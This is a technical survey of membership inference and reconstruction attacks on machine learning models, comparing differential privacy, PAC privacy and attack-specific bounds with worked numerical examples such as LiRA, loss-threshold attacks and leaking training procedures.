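Zhu and colleagues work with PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which limits the success of an attacker who knows the random procedure the developer used to pick the training data but not which data it picked. In their system, the developer prepares 128 subsets of a pool, with each person in exactly half of them, and trains a model on each. The developer then picks one subset at random and keeps the choice secret. Users see only the predictions of the model trained on that subset, not its weights.

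The developer controls the mutual information B, a measure of how much the answers reveal about the secret subset. If p is the prior success rate and s the success rate after seeing the answers, then

s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

for any attack goal. Before each answer, the system compares the predictions of all 128 models. If they agree, the answer reveals nothing about which subset is in use and needs no noise. The more they disagree, the more noise the system adds.

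On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues limited membership inference to a success rate of at most 51.08% after a million queries. Classification accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model trained on the whole pool without noise. They describe the limit as matching ε = 0.04, but only the success rate matches. Their limit does not cover an attacker who knows every other record, as differential privacy with ε = 0.04 would.

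That restriction is stricter than it seems. The proof allows the attacker to know the list of 128 subsets. If the attacker also learns whether a dozen particular people were in the training data, usually only one subset on the list will fit, which reveals everyone else's membership without querying the model. Keeping the list secret would make this much harder, but the guarantee doesn't assume that the list is secret.

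### Leaking procedures that meet the definitions

A definition of privacy ought to exclude procedures that plainly publish people's data. Lowy and colleagues collected several definitions that fail this test.

The definition of Izzo and colleagues is one example. Suppose a procedure publishes one of its n training records with probability nη and otherwise publishes nothing. With 1,000 records and η = 0.001, it exposes somebody's complete record every time it runs. Yet the attacker is right about any particular person in the pool at most 50.1% of the time, because the published record almost always belongs to someone else. Izzo and colleagues use a similar procedure to prove that their definition is weaker than differential privacy, and acknowledge that developers may need to check the output for such leaks.

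A privacy definition that Bassily and colleagues proposed in 2013 requires that a simulator without a person's record be able to produce much the same output. Suppose each record is a 0 or a 1, and everyone knows that the number of ones is even. The other records then determine the missing one, so the simulator can reconstruct the entire data set. A procedure that publishes every record therefore satisfies this definition with ε = δ = 0.

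Practical membership privacy rules out the first of these leaks when δ = 0, because a person's record can be published only if that person is a member, and no finite ε̃ allows an outcome that is possible only for members. A positive δ allows the leak. Publishing one of 100 training records at random satisfies the definition with ε̃ = 0 and δ = 0.01, and Lowy and colleagues used the same n and δ in their simulations of the Gaussian mechanism. Adding Gaussian noise to an average is very different from publishing a record, but a reader can't distinguish the two from ε̃ and δ alone. Ordinary differential privacy has the same weakness when δ is this large.

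PAC privacy also allows rare but complete leaks, because it limits mutual information, which is an average. The total budget for a million queries would permit a different procedure that reveals the entire secret subset about once in 21,000 runs.

### Two totals that reveal a salary

Limits for uninformed attackers have a more general weakness that appears once someone publishes a second result. Suppose an attacker wants to know what Anna earns at a company with 101 employees. The attacker knows that salaries there follow a bell curve with an average of £40,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000.

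1. The company publishes its exact payroll, £4,063,000. That is £23,000 more than expected, but any of the 101 employees could account for it. The attacker's best estimate of Anna's salary rises from £40,000 to about £40,228, and its standard error falls only from £10,000 to about £9,950.
2. Alternatively, the company publishes the exact payroll without Anna, £4,009,000. On its own, this total reveals nothing about her.
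3. If the company publishes both, the attacker subtracts one from the other and learns that Anna earns exactly £54,000.

Each total alone is safe against an attacker who doesn't know the other salaries, but the second total gives the attacker all they need to know about those salaries. Publishing even the first total exactly violates differential privacy, because an attacker who already knew the other 100 salaries could do the same subtraction. If the company added enough noise to make each total ε-differentially private, the two together would be 2ε-differentially private, whatever else the attacker knew.

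Lowy and colleagues concede that an attacker's uncertainty may shrink as more results come out, and that guarantees of practical membership privacy can't be combined across releases as differential privacy guarantees can. Kaissis and colleagues likewise concede that their limit may fail if the attacker obtains auxiliary information. They note that no definition based on restricted background knowledge holds across a series of releases in which each can depend on the last.

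Zhu and colleagues solve part of this problem. After each answer, their system works out what an ideal attacker would now believe about the secret subset and uses that to set the amount of noise in the next answer, so the total leakage is the sum of the leakage from each answer. In the payroll example, a company that tracked attackers' beliefs in this way would see that the second total had become dangerous and add noise to it. The method works only if attackers learn about the secret from the system's answers alone. If a tax office or a former employee discloses the second total, the company's calculation will be wrong without the company knowing.

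### Reporting both figures

The researchers who propose these limits mostly don't want them to replace differential privacy. Lowy and colleagues say they studied practical membership privacy to understand differential privacy better, and they don't recommend it as a substitute. Kaissis and colleagues suggest a "privacy certificate" that reports each model's risk against both the worst-case attacker and the attacker the developer considers realistic.

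For a model trained with DP-SGD, this is a reasonable answer to the payroll example. Kaissis and colleagues prove that if the attacker they model learns more, protection can weaken only to the worst-case guarantee. A hospital could report, for example, that outsiders who know only its patient population succeed at most 55% of the time, and that nobody can succeed more than 73% of the time, whatever they learn later.

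The second figure is useful only if it is low enough. At ε = 8 it is 99.97%, so a hospital whose assumptions about the attacker proved wrong would have almost no proven protection against membership inference. Developers who use the first figure to justify less noise, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, raise the second. PAC privacy doesn't provide a second figure, because its noise depends on how much the 128 models disagree rather than on how much one record could change an answer.

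## Limits on a single attack rule, and on models trained without added noise

Developers train most models without adding noise. These models usually don't satisfy differential privacy for any useful ε, so limits on attacks against them have to be derived another way. Some researchers fix the attack rule and calculate how well it can do. Others allow any rule but make assumptions about the data and the training algorithm.

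### Guessing membership from the loss

Yeom and colleagues analyze an attacker who sees only the model's loss on the target record. They assume that the loss always lies between 0 and a ceiling B. The attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. The advantage follows in three steps:

1. For a random member, the chance of the answer "non-member" is the average training loss divided by B.
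2. For a random non-member, it is the average loss on new data divided by B.
3. Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which here equals the second chance minus the first.

Therefore

advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / B

If B is 4, the average training loss 0.2 and the average test loss 0.6, the advantage is 0.1 and the attacker is right 55% of the time. When the loss is 1 for a misclassified record and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the attacker answers "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. An image classifier that is 8 percentage points more accurate on training data than on new data gives this attacker an advantage of 0.08.

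The proof works for any training algorithm, but it assumes that the records are drawn independently from one population. The result is an average over records and training sets, and it applies only to this rule. On a classifier with the same 8-point gap, Carlini and colleagues found that the loss threshold was right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.20.

An attacker who knows how the model's errors are distributed can choose the threshold well. Yeom and colleagues work this out for regression, where the model predicts a number. They assume that errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation r times as large on new data as on training data. The advantage is then

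erf(r · k) − erf(k), where k = √(ln r / (r² − 1))

This is 0.05 if errors are 10% larger on new data and 0.32 if they are twice as large. No rule that uses only the size of the error can do better under these assumptions.

*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) proves a limit on the advantage of any attack rule that thresholds a score based on the loss. Suppose that swapping one training record changes the loss on any record by at most β and the score by at most Lβ. The attacker's decision can then change only if the score is within Lβ of the threshold. If Q is the highest density of scores, the advantage is at most 2QLβ. With β = 0.01, L = 1 and Q = 5, that is 0.1. But neural networks often have losses close to zero on most records, so the scores cluster there, and Q can be large enough to raise the limit above 1.

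### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, although some are easy to classify even for a model that never trained on them. LiRA, the attack of Carlini and colleagues, compares each record only with itself:

1. The attacker trains many imitation models on data from the same population, half of them with the target record and half without.
2. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that the model gives to the target's true label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
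3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the target and another to those trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the real model, converts its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.
5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker answers "member".

Suppose the converted values centre on 2 without the target (a confidence of 88%) and on 5 with it (99.3%), both with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model is 98.9% confident, the converted value is 4.5 and the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. Another photograph may be so easy that every model is 99.9% confident about it. The loss rule would flag this photograph before the first, while LiRA would give it a ratio near 1.

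At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories instead of ten. The loss rule identified none on either. The version of LiRA that trains imitation models only without the target needs less computation and achieved at least 80% of the full attack's true positive rate.

### A bound on the likelihood-ratio attack

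Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, bound LiRA's advantage using three properties of the target record and the model:

- Data uncertainty is the chance that a record with these features has a different label. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog has high data uncertainty.
- Uncertainty from limited training data is how much the model's confidence would vary if the developer had drawn a different training set.
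- Calibration error is how far the average confidence of models trained on the record exceeds the true probability of its label.

They assume that the attacker has enough imitation models to learn both curves exactly and queries the real model once. They also assume that the model's confidences follow Dirichlet distributions, a flexible family for probabilities that add up to one. Then

advantage ≤ √(KL(without‖with) + KL(with‖without))

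where KL measures how far apart the distributions of the model's output are with and without the record in training.

The table applies this formula to an attacker who sees only the confidence in the true label. The base case uses the main settings from their simulations.

| Situation | Average confidence without the record | Average confidence with it | Bound on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50% | 60% | 0.46 |
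| More overconfident | 50% | 70% | 0.95 |
| More uncertain label | 20% | 24% | 0.25 |
| Less training data, so confidence varies more | 50% | 60% | 0.37 |

The bound is loose. In the base case, the best possible advantage under the same assumptions is about 0.18. The usual form of Pinsker's inequality would halve every figure in the last column.

In simulations by Zhu, Guo and colleagues, the advantage rose with overconfidence and fell with both kinds of uncertainty, as the bound predicts. Attackers did best when the model released its confidence in every label, less well with only the true label's confidence, and worst with only a list of plausible labels. However, the researchers computed the "true" advantage from assumed Dirichlet distributions instead of attacking trained networks. They checked that these distributions fitted the outputs of two image classifiers, each trained on 4,000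 pictures. The simulations therefore show that the formula tracks the assumed model, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on real networks.

The finding about limited data holds only if overconfidence stays the same. In practice, a model trained on less data usually overfits more, so the finding doesn't show that small training sets are safer. The bound applies to a single record, averaged over the training sets that record might have belonged to. But to use it, a developer would need the true probability of the record's label, which is rarely known.

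### Models built from averages

Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) study all attack rules at once in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They compare the distribution of the model paired with a random member of its training set to the distribution of the model paired with a fresh record from the population. When members and non-members are equally likely, the best advantage any attack can achieve is the total variation distance between these two distributions. The worst-case calculation for DP-SGD uses the same distance, but here it is an average over training sets and records.

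The averaging is unavoidable in this approach. For any fixed training set, an attack rule that happens to contain the membership list is always right. A useful limit must therefore treat the training set as random, so it describes the training procedure rather than any particular model.

The analysis assumes that records are independent, and that the training procedure ignores their order and gives the same result if every record is duplicated. The first limit covers models that depend on the data only through averages, such as ordinary linear regression with more records than predictors. With 20 predictors, the fitted model depends on 230 averages, each taken over the product of two predictors or of a predictor and the outcome. If the averaged quantities vary continuously and don't have extremely heavy tails, the best attack's advantage is at most a constant divided by √n, plus a smaller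 term, where n is the number of records, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the limit.

The constant depends on the number of averages, so it can be large. Suppose each of 10,000 records contains d independent numbers that follow a standard bell curve, and the model publishes the average of each number across the records. An attacker who knows the population can then do the following.

| Averages published (d) | Best advantage |
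|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | over 0.999 |

A member shifts each average very slightly towards their own value. One such shift is too small to detect among 10,000 people, but the attacker can add up a million of them. The early attacks on genomic data used this effect.

An attack may fail because the attacker knows too little about the population. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that, for some averages, any successful attack needs many more sample records from the population than the training set contains. According to the paper, current attacks may not make full use of what an attacker knows, so their failure is weak evidence of privacy.

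### Data with few possible values

Aubinais and colleagues prove another limit that covers every training procedure of the kind they study, even one that publishes how often each record occurs. It requires data with separate possible values, such as combinations of sex, age band and region. If value k has probability p_k, then

advantage ≤ C / (2√n), where C is the sum of √(p_k(1 − p_k)) over all values

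With K equally likely values, C is √(K − 1). For 101 values and 10,000 records, the limit is 0.05. The protection comes from people sharing the same values, so it disappears when there are more possible values than records. For example, thirty yes-or-no fields allow about a billion combinations, and if these are equally likely, the formula gives no limit even with a million records.

Developers can create such data by rounding. Aubinais and colleagues grouped handwritten digits from MNIST into clusters and trained classifiers on the clustered images. With 10,000 images and the coarsest clustering, the limit on advantage was 0.02, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 97.1%. The guarantee holds only if the developer chose the clusters without looking at the training images.

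An attacker's average advantage can be low even when the advantage against someone with an unusual record is high. Suppose almost everyone has one of 100 equally common values, but one person in 100,000 has a rare one. A procedure publishes how many of 10,000 people have each value. The limit on the average advantage is about 0.05. For someone with the rare value, the attacker answers "member" if the count for that value is above zero, which is right for every member and wrong for about 10% of non-members. The attacker's advantage against that person is therefore about 0.90.

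### Models that fit their training data exactly

Aubinais and colleagues also prove an opposite result for regression models that overfit. They assume that the outcome varies continuously even among people with identical features, so a model has practically no chance of predicting a new person's outcome exactly. If training continues until the loss on every training record is almost zero, an attacker can recognise members by their low loss. As the training loss approaches zero, the best attack's advantage approaches 1.

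Linear regression shows both results. With more predictors than records, the model fits the training data perfectly and the attacker can identify every member. Once records outnumber predictors, the attacker's best possible advantage starts to fall, and it approaches zero as the number of records grows.

Aubinais and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a noisy wave-shaped function. After 2,500 steps, every training record had a loss below one in a million, and almost no new record did. An attacker could therefore use that loss as a threshold to separate members from non-members almost perfectly. But the attacker would have to know that training had run long enough, because the same threshold would have failed before about 2,000 steps.

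The theorem doesn't extend to most classifiers. A classifier can have a tiny loss on a new photograph of a cat, so a tiny loss doesn't prove membership. Aubinais and colleagues extend the result only to a special kind of two-layer network that sorts records into two classes.

### The best possible attacker

Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, take a more general approach, with an attacker who knows the population, the training algorithm and the finished weights, and has unlimited computing power. The attacker calculates the probability of each possible answer given everything they have seen, then picks the most likely one. If this attacker is 70% sure of the answer half the time and 60% sure the other half, they are right 65% of the time, and no other attacker with the same information can do better.

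This limit needs no assumption about the algorithm or the loss, and it covers attributes as well as membership. It is an average over training sets and targets. It is hard to compute because it depends on how likely the training algorithm was to produce exactly these weights with and without the target.

A looser limit uses mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer on average. It has the same form as the limit in PAC privacy. If the starting odds are even and the mutual information is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), an attack succeeds at most about 60% of the time.

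Del Grosso and colleagues could calculate both limits for linear regression with 20 predictors and bell-curve noise. The attacker knew everyone's predictors and had to decide whether a given outcome was in the training data. For a typical draw of the predictors, the information limit on the success rate is about 79% with 40 records and 64% with 140. The best attacker's success rate stayed below this limit and approached 50% as the number of records grew.

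Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, also measure membership leakage by mutual information. They show that this leakage falls as the training set grows and as the developer increases regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. Their measure is an average, as in PAC privacy. Heavier regularisation doesn't help if the model is a single average, because the penalty shrinks that average by a known factor and the attacker can scale it back up. Regularisation can help more when it stops a model from fitting each training record exactly.

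### Records that a small gap did not protect

Yeom and colleagues' formula does not imply that a model with little overfitting is safe. Del Grosso and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model predicts exactly the right number for every training record and misses by about 0.01 on everything else. The gap in loss is only about 0.01, but an attacker who checks whether the error is exactly zero identifies every member. Yeom and colleagues also construct a sabotaged training algorithm that leaks membership while overfitting hardly more than the original.

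Both examples are artificial. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) found the problem in ordinary models. They looked for records with few similar neighbours, which are likely to have an unusual influence on the model, instead of trying to classify every record. They then used imitation models to detect that influence, and identified some members with high precision even though the attacked models showed little overfitting.

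Carlini and colleagues later tested a version of this attack on stronger image classifiers, applying it only to the 10% of records furthest from their neighbours. On CIFAR-10 it was right 53.5% of the time overall, compared with 59.4% for the loss rule. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 2.2% of members, while the loss rule identified none. In a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, about 96% of the records it flagged at that rate would be members.

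They also found that ranking models by the gap can put them in the wrong order of vulnerability to attack. All their image classifiers had 100% accuracy on their training data. On new data, the CIFAR-10 models were 90% accurate and the ImageNet models 65%, so the ImageNet models overfitted much more. Yet at low false positive rates, LiRA identified a larger share of the CIFAR-10 members.

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) helps explain why some records are more exposed than others. In linear regression with normally distributed data, it calculates a separate loss gap for each record, which shows differences that an average over all records would hide. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it is larger for people whose outcomes are far from what the true relationship predicts and whose features give them more leverage over the fitted line.

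### Models of present size

None of these results gives a useful proven limit for a large language model. The limit for averages doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The limit for data with few possible values isn't useful for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of even ten tokens. Both limits also assume independent records, but web pages often contain text copied from other pages.

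Del Grosso and colleagues could not compute their best attacker even for an image classifier with about 440,000 weights, far fewer than the billions in current language models. They ran simpler attacks instead, which can show that a model leaks but not that it is safe.

Large training sets seem to help protect the average person's privacy. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) concludes that larger and more diverse training sets generally reduce the precision of attacks. Language models are also trained on much of their text only once or a few times, which tends to keep the gap between training and test loss small. Under Yeom and colleagues' formula, a small gap means their simplest loss-based attacker gains very little.

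LiRA, a stronger attack, is harder to test at that scale because it normally requires training dozens or hundreds of imitation models. The largest models in Carlini and colleagues' experiments were the image classifier ResNet-50 and a small version of GPT-2. They trained the GPT-2 model for 20 passes over half a million sentences. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 1.4% of the training sentences.

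## Why a limit on one attack is not a limit on every attack

Yeom and colleagues' formula for the loss attack is exact, but it applies only to that attack. Other attacks can still identify members of some models' training sets when the gap between training and test loss is small.

### One function or all of them

Let P be the distribution of what the attacker sees (the finished model and the target record) when the target was in the training data, and Q the distribution when it was not. An attack rule is a function f that turns what the attacker sees into a probability of answering "member". Its advantage is

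advantage(f) = (average of f under P) − (average of f under Q)

A bound on every attack limits the largest value of this difference over all functions f, while a bound on one attack limits it only for a single f. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines a procedure as secure against membership inference only if the limit holds for every attacker.

The advantage of one attack is only a lower bound on the best attacker's advantage. If a model has no gap between training and test loss, the loss attack's advantage is 0, but the best attacker's could be anything from 0 to 1.

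Checking several rules separately can miss an attack that combines the information they use. Suppose a training program tosses a coin and stores the result in the last bit of one weight. It stores the same result in the last bit of a second weight if the target is a member, and the opposite result if not. Each bit is 1 half the time whether or not the target is a member, so a rule that reads only one of them has an advantage of 0. A rule that compares the two bits is always right, so its advantage is 1.

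The difference also matters when someone processes the model after training, for example by compressing it. If the processing is g, an attacker who applies rule f to the processed model is applying the combined rule "first g, then f" to the original, and a limit on all rules covers that combination. Differential privacy still holds after processing for the same reason. The processed model is in a set O exactly when the original is in the set of models that g maps into O, and the definition of differential privacy covers every set of models.

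A bound on one attack rule can fail after the model is processed further, even if the rule stays the same. For example, a program could compare the two bits and adjust the model so that its loss on the target is low only when they match. The program never uses the training data, but it raises the loss attack's advantage from 0 to 1.

### A model with its training set in the spare digits

A hospital has 10,000 patient records of 100 characters each. Its training program fits a diagnostic model with a million weights, using only public data. The prediction software ignores everything after the fourth decimal place of each weight, so the program stores the patient records in the next three places, one character per weight. A weight of 0.3172 becomes 0.3172065, where 065 is the standard code for the letter A.

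The model's loss on a patient is the same whether or not the hospital included that patient, so the loss attack has an advantage of 0. Yeom and colleagues' formula correctly gives 0 too. LiRA and every other attack that only queries the model also fail. But an attacker who downloads the weights and reads the digits has an advantage of 1 and gets every record in full.

Differential privacy rules this program out. Let O be the set of models whose digits contain the target's record. The program produces a model in O with probability 1 if the target is in the data and 0 if not, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. No ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, and every program meets the definition when δ is 1.

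Yeom and colleagues mention models that simply encode their training data, but concede that this leak is obvious and that such models may not work well. They therefore designed a training program that hides the leak in the model's ordinary answers.

### A training program that colludes with the attacker

The program and the attacker share a few keys, which are numbers that determine how to scramble a record. The scheme works as follows:

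1. For each training record and each key, the program scrambles the record's features into a random-looking input and chooses a random-looking label for it.
2. It adds these artificial records to the training data and trains the model in the usual way.
3. To test a target, the attacker scrambles the target's features with each key and queries the model on the results.
4. The attacker answers "member" if the model returns the chosen label every time.

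If the target is not a member, the model was not trained on the scrambled inputs and can match their labels only by luck. With ten possible labels and three keys, all three labels match about one time in a thousand.

Yeom and colleagues prove that the leak need not show up as overfitting. Their proof uses a version in which the model looks up the artificial answers in a table, and it assumes that a record's features determine its label. Apart from the small chance that a fresh record is already in the training data, the scheme increases the gap between training and test loss by at most

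k · n · B / 2^d

where k is the number of keys, n the number of records, B the largest possible loss and d the number of bits in a record's features. For three keys, 10,000 records, B = 1 and 100 bits, the increase is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

They also trained real image classifiers this way, with three keys. The table gives results for their larger networks.

| Images | Accuracy lost through the scheme | Gap between training and test accuracy | Colluding attacker's advantage |
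|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 points | under 2 points | at least 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7 points | up to 52 points | at least 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1 points | 80 points or more | about 0.98 |

On MNIST, an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model classifies an image correctly has an advantage below 0.02, while the colluding attacker has at least 0.9 against the same models.

The example matters for ordinary models, even though an honest developer would not run such a program, because the loss formula holds whether or not the program has been sabotaged. The formula therefore can't be the reason that an honest developer's model is private. A developer who relies on it also needs evidence that the program doesn't leak in some other way, which is hard to get for closed-source software or a cloud service.

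Differential privacy also limits the colluding attacker if the guarantee covers the whole program. Suppose a developer checks only the final training stage and finds it satisfies ε = 1 for replacing one record. Replacing one patient now replaces four records, the original and three artificial ones, so the guarantee for a patient weakens to ε = 4 and the limit on advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.96.

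### One record in ten thousand

Izzo and colleagues' definition of privacy permits a procedure that publishes one of its training records at random. With 10,000 records, the best attacker answers "member" only if the published record is the target's. The attacker identifies 0.01% of members and never mislabels a non-member, so its advantage is 0.0001.

This limit holds for every attack rule, so it doesn't have the loss formula's weakness. But it is misleading because it is an average, and every run still exposes someone's complete record.

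Let O contain only the target's record. The procedure publishes that record with probability 0.0001 if the target is in the data and never otherwise, so δ must be at least 0.0001 however large ε is. The procedure satisfies (0, 0.0001)-differential privacy, because replacing the target doesn't change the chance that anyone else's record is published.

Whether differential privacy rules out this kind of leak depends on δ. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that developers often set δ inversely proportional to the number of records. If δ equals one divided by that number, the procedure satisfies differential privacy. A smaller δ still allows a version that publishes a record in some runs and nothing in the others.

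| δ, with 10,000 records | How often the procedure may publish a record |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | every run |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 run in 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 run in 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 run in 10,000 |
| 0 | never |

Comparing procedures by advantage alone can therefore be badly misleading. Gaussian noise that leaves the two cases one standard deviation apart allows an advantage of 0.383, nearly 4,000 times as much as publishing a random record, but the noise never lets an attacker be certain about anyone.

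The full set of (ε, δ) pairs distinguishes the noise from the procedure that publishes a record. With the noise, the smallest possible δ keeps falling towards zero as ε grows, but with the procedure it is 0.0001 at every ε.

### Membership as the "most significant bit"

Mahloujifar and colleagues call membership the "most significant bit" of information about a record. They argue that if membership inference fails, attacks that reveal more, such as reconstruction, will fail too.

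The argument works by turning a reconstruction attack into a membership attack. Suppose an attack recovers the target's record exactly with probability γ when the record is in the training data, and produces the same record with probability β when it is not. A membership attacker can run this attack and answer "member" if the output matches the target. The advantage is γ − β. If no membership attack can have an advantage above A, then

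γ ≤ A + β

For a record that is hard to guess, β is close to zero, so a limit of 0.05 on membership advantage limits the probability of exact reconstruction to about 5%. Balle and colleagues make a similar argument for approximate reconstruction, where the membership attacker has to choose between two candidates that are far enough apart.

The claim is therefore right if "fails" means that every membership attack fails, including the one built from the reconstruction attack. The failure of a single membership attack does not rule out reconstruction. The loss attack was useless against the hospital's model, even though the digits contained all 10,000 records.

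Even a limit on every attack has to be very low to protect against an attacker who doesn't care whose record they recover. Adding up the inequality over n people shows that an attack can recover about n · A hard-to-guess records on average. With 10,000 people and A = 0.0001, that is one record, the same number the procedure above publishes. With A = 0.05, it could be 500.

Membership inference and reconstruction also harm people in different ways. Cohen and colleagues point out that a membership attacker must already have the target's record, while reconstruction can reveal a record the attacker has never seen.

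### Why safety from reconstruction is not enough

But a limit on reconstructing records does not imply a limit on membership inference. Suppose each record consists of 100 random bits, and a procedure publishes a 40-bit fingerprint of each of 10,000 training records. Anyone who has a record can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. A non-member matches by chance about once in 100 million times, so the membership attacker's advantage is almost 1. But about 10¹⁸ possible records share each fingerprint, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power has practically no chance of reconstructing a record from its fingerprint.

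Differential privacy with a large ε can leave the same gap, because it can still stop attacks that require a hard guess. Suppose a record is a list of 100 numbers, and the attacker knows only that it lies in a ball of radius 1. Even at ε = 50, Balle and colleagues' bound limits the attacker's chance of guessing within half a unit of the record to about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

An attacker can try to turn membership inference into reconstruction by guessing a record and testing whether it was in the training data. Salem and colleagues prove that if the attacker tests one random guess from equally likely records, the reconstruction advantage is only the membership advantage divided by the number of possible records. For 100-bit records, that number is about 10³⁰.

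Testing every candidate works better when there are few of them. Yeom and colleagues tried to infer patients' genetic markers from a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They tested each possible marker with a membership attack, which worked better than an established attribute attack.

When an attacker tries to reconstruct training data by running a membership test on many candidate records, false positives become the main obstacle. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, work out when this approach succeeds for an attacker who designs the population the training data come from. For 1,000 training records and a tolerated failure rate of about 1%, their construction uses 100 million candidates. A membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 100,000 false alarms, against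 at most 1,000 correct identifications. The false positive rate has to be around one in ten billion. A test with that rate that recognised half the members would recover about 500 records, almost always with no false ones.

Levi and Dagan also prove that some leakage is unavoidable for a class of learning problems with bowl-shaped loss functions. If an algorithm learns accurately from every population using close to the fewest possible records, then for at least one population an attacker can reconstruct a fixed share of its training records. The proof requires the number of features in each record to grow at least as the eighth power of the number of records. For 100 records, that is 10¹⁶ features, ignoring constant factors. Levi and Dagan stress that these are worst-case results and don't show that a particular model trained on particular data is vulnerable.

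Resistance to reconstruction does protect membership if it holds against attackers who have already narrowed the record down to two candidates. Balle and colleagues prove this for exact reconstruction. Suppose an attacker considers one candidate 73.1% likely and the other 26.9% likely. Without the model, the attacker's best guess is right 73.1% of the time. If seeing the model never lets the attacker do better, for any pair of candidates and any other training data, then the training procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

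### What an explanation of privacy would have to do

Cohen and colleagues observe that researchers have definitions of protecting privacy and of attacking it, but no good definition of privacy itself. A procedure that violates differential privacy may still be safe, and showing that it is unsafe usually takes an actual attack. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, describe the failure of known attacks as necessary but not sufficient for privacy, because someone may invent a better attack.

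This leaves many models with neither a useful guarantee nor a known successful attack. Cummings and colleagues call for auditing tools that explain how a system protects privacy instead of only measuring leakage. For a trained model, such an explanation would have to do four things:

1. Cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The loss formula does not, as the hospital's model shows.
2. Give informative numbers for the actual model. Differential privacy with ε = 8 covers every attack, but it allows a success rate of 99.97% in the membership game.
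3. Name the property of training that is responsible. A proof may rely on added noise when something else stops the attacks. Cummings and colleagues cite studies in which limiting each record's influence, without adding noise, greatly weakened the best attacks.
4. Predict when protection will fail. A person's exposure can depend on who else is in the training data, so deleting other people's records can change it. An audit has to start again after such a deletion, while an explanation would predict the effect.

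A limit can meet some of these requirements and miss others. For example, a limit on attackers who know only the population may be low because of what they don't know, but it fails when a second release gives them the missing information, as with the two payroll totals.

### The case for a limit matched to the threat

Developers may reasonably object that they have particular risks to manage and don't need a complete explanation of privacy. Cherubin and colleagues give the example of a census. Nearly everybody takes part, so membership is not sensitive, but a person's race or age may be. Under differential privacy, any leak about a record is a violation. Preventing membership inference here would require noise that makes the model less accurate without addressing a real concern. A developer who needs to protect only one field can use less noise.

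Cummings and colleagues add that differential privacy may be too conservative when some of the attackers it covers cannot exist in practice. They also report that many large deployments use values of ε that offer little meaningful privacy. A low limit on a narrower set of attacks may protect people better than a limit that covers every attack but is so high that it permits almost anything.

This is a good argument for restricting the attacker's goal, knowledge or access, but not for restricting the attack rule. Cherubin and colleagues' analysis of attribute inference covers every way of guessing the chosen field, and it still holds if someone processes the model further. The hospital's model is also safe from every attacker who can only send queries, because its answers don't depend on the patients. The hospital can enforce that restriction by keeping the weights secret, and it knows the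 protection ends if someone steals them. But it can't make attackers use the loss.

Narrowing the goal to particular attributes means each one needs its own limit, because a low limit on inferring age doesn't imply a low limit on inferring race. A combination of two fields also needs its own limit if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone.

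## Experiments in which defences stopped one attack and failed against another

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defences with no proven limit on how much an attack can learn. They found far larger leaks than the usual tests suggest. They blamed the difference on tests that average results over all records, use attacks that aren't adapted to the defence, and compare the defence with badly tuned DP-SGD.

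### Five defences and their first tests

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident and then scrambles the confidence scores that users see. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, tried nine attacks on it, including LiRA and some that use only the predicted label. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best attacks identified 13.5% of members on average without HAMP and 0.8% with it.
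- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too far. When the average loss of a batch drops below a target, training stops pushing it down and often pushes it back up. Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, scored attacks by their average success, used one loss threshold for all records and left out label-only attacks as strictly weaker.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. For each training record, models that never saw it provide the answer from which a final model learns. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021) aims the first stage at attackers who query the model once, on the target itself.
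- Data-free distillation trains one model on the private data and a second on artificial images that the first has labelled. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier membership test. Some developers had argued for its privacy by showing that the artificial images look unlike the real ones.
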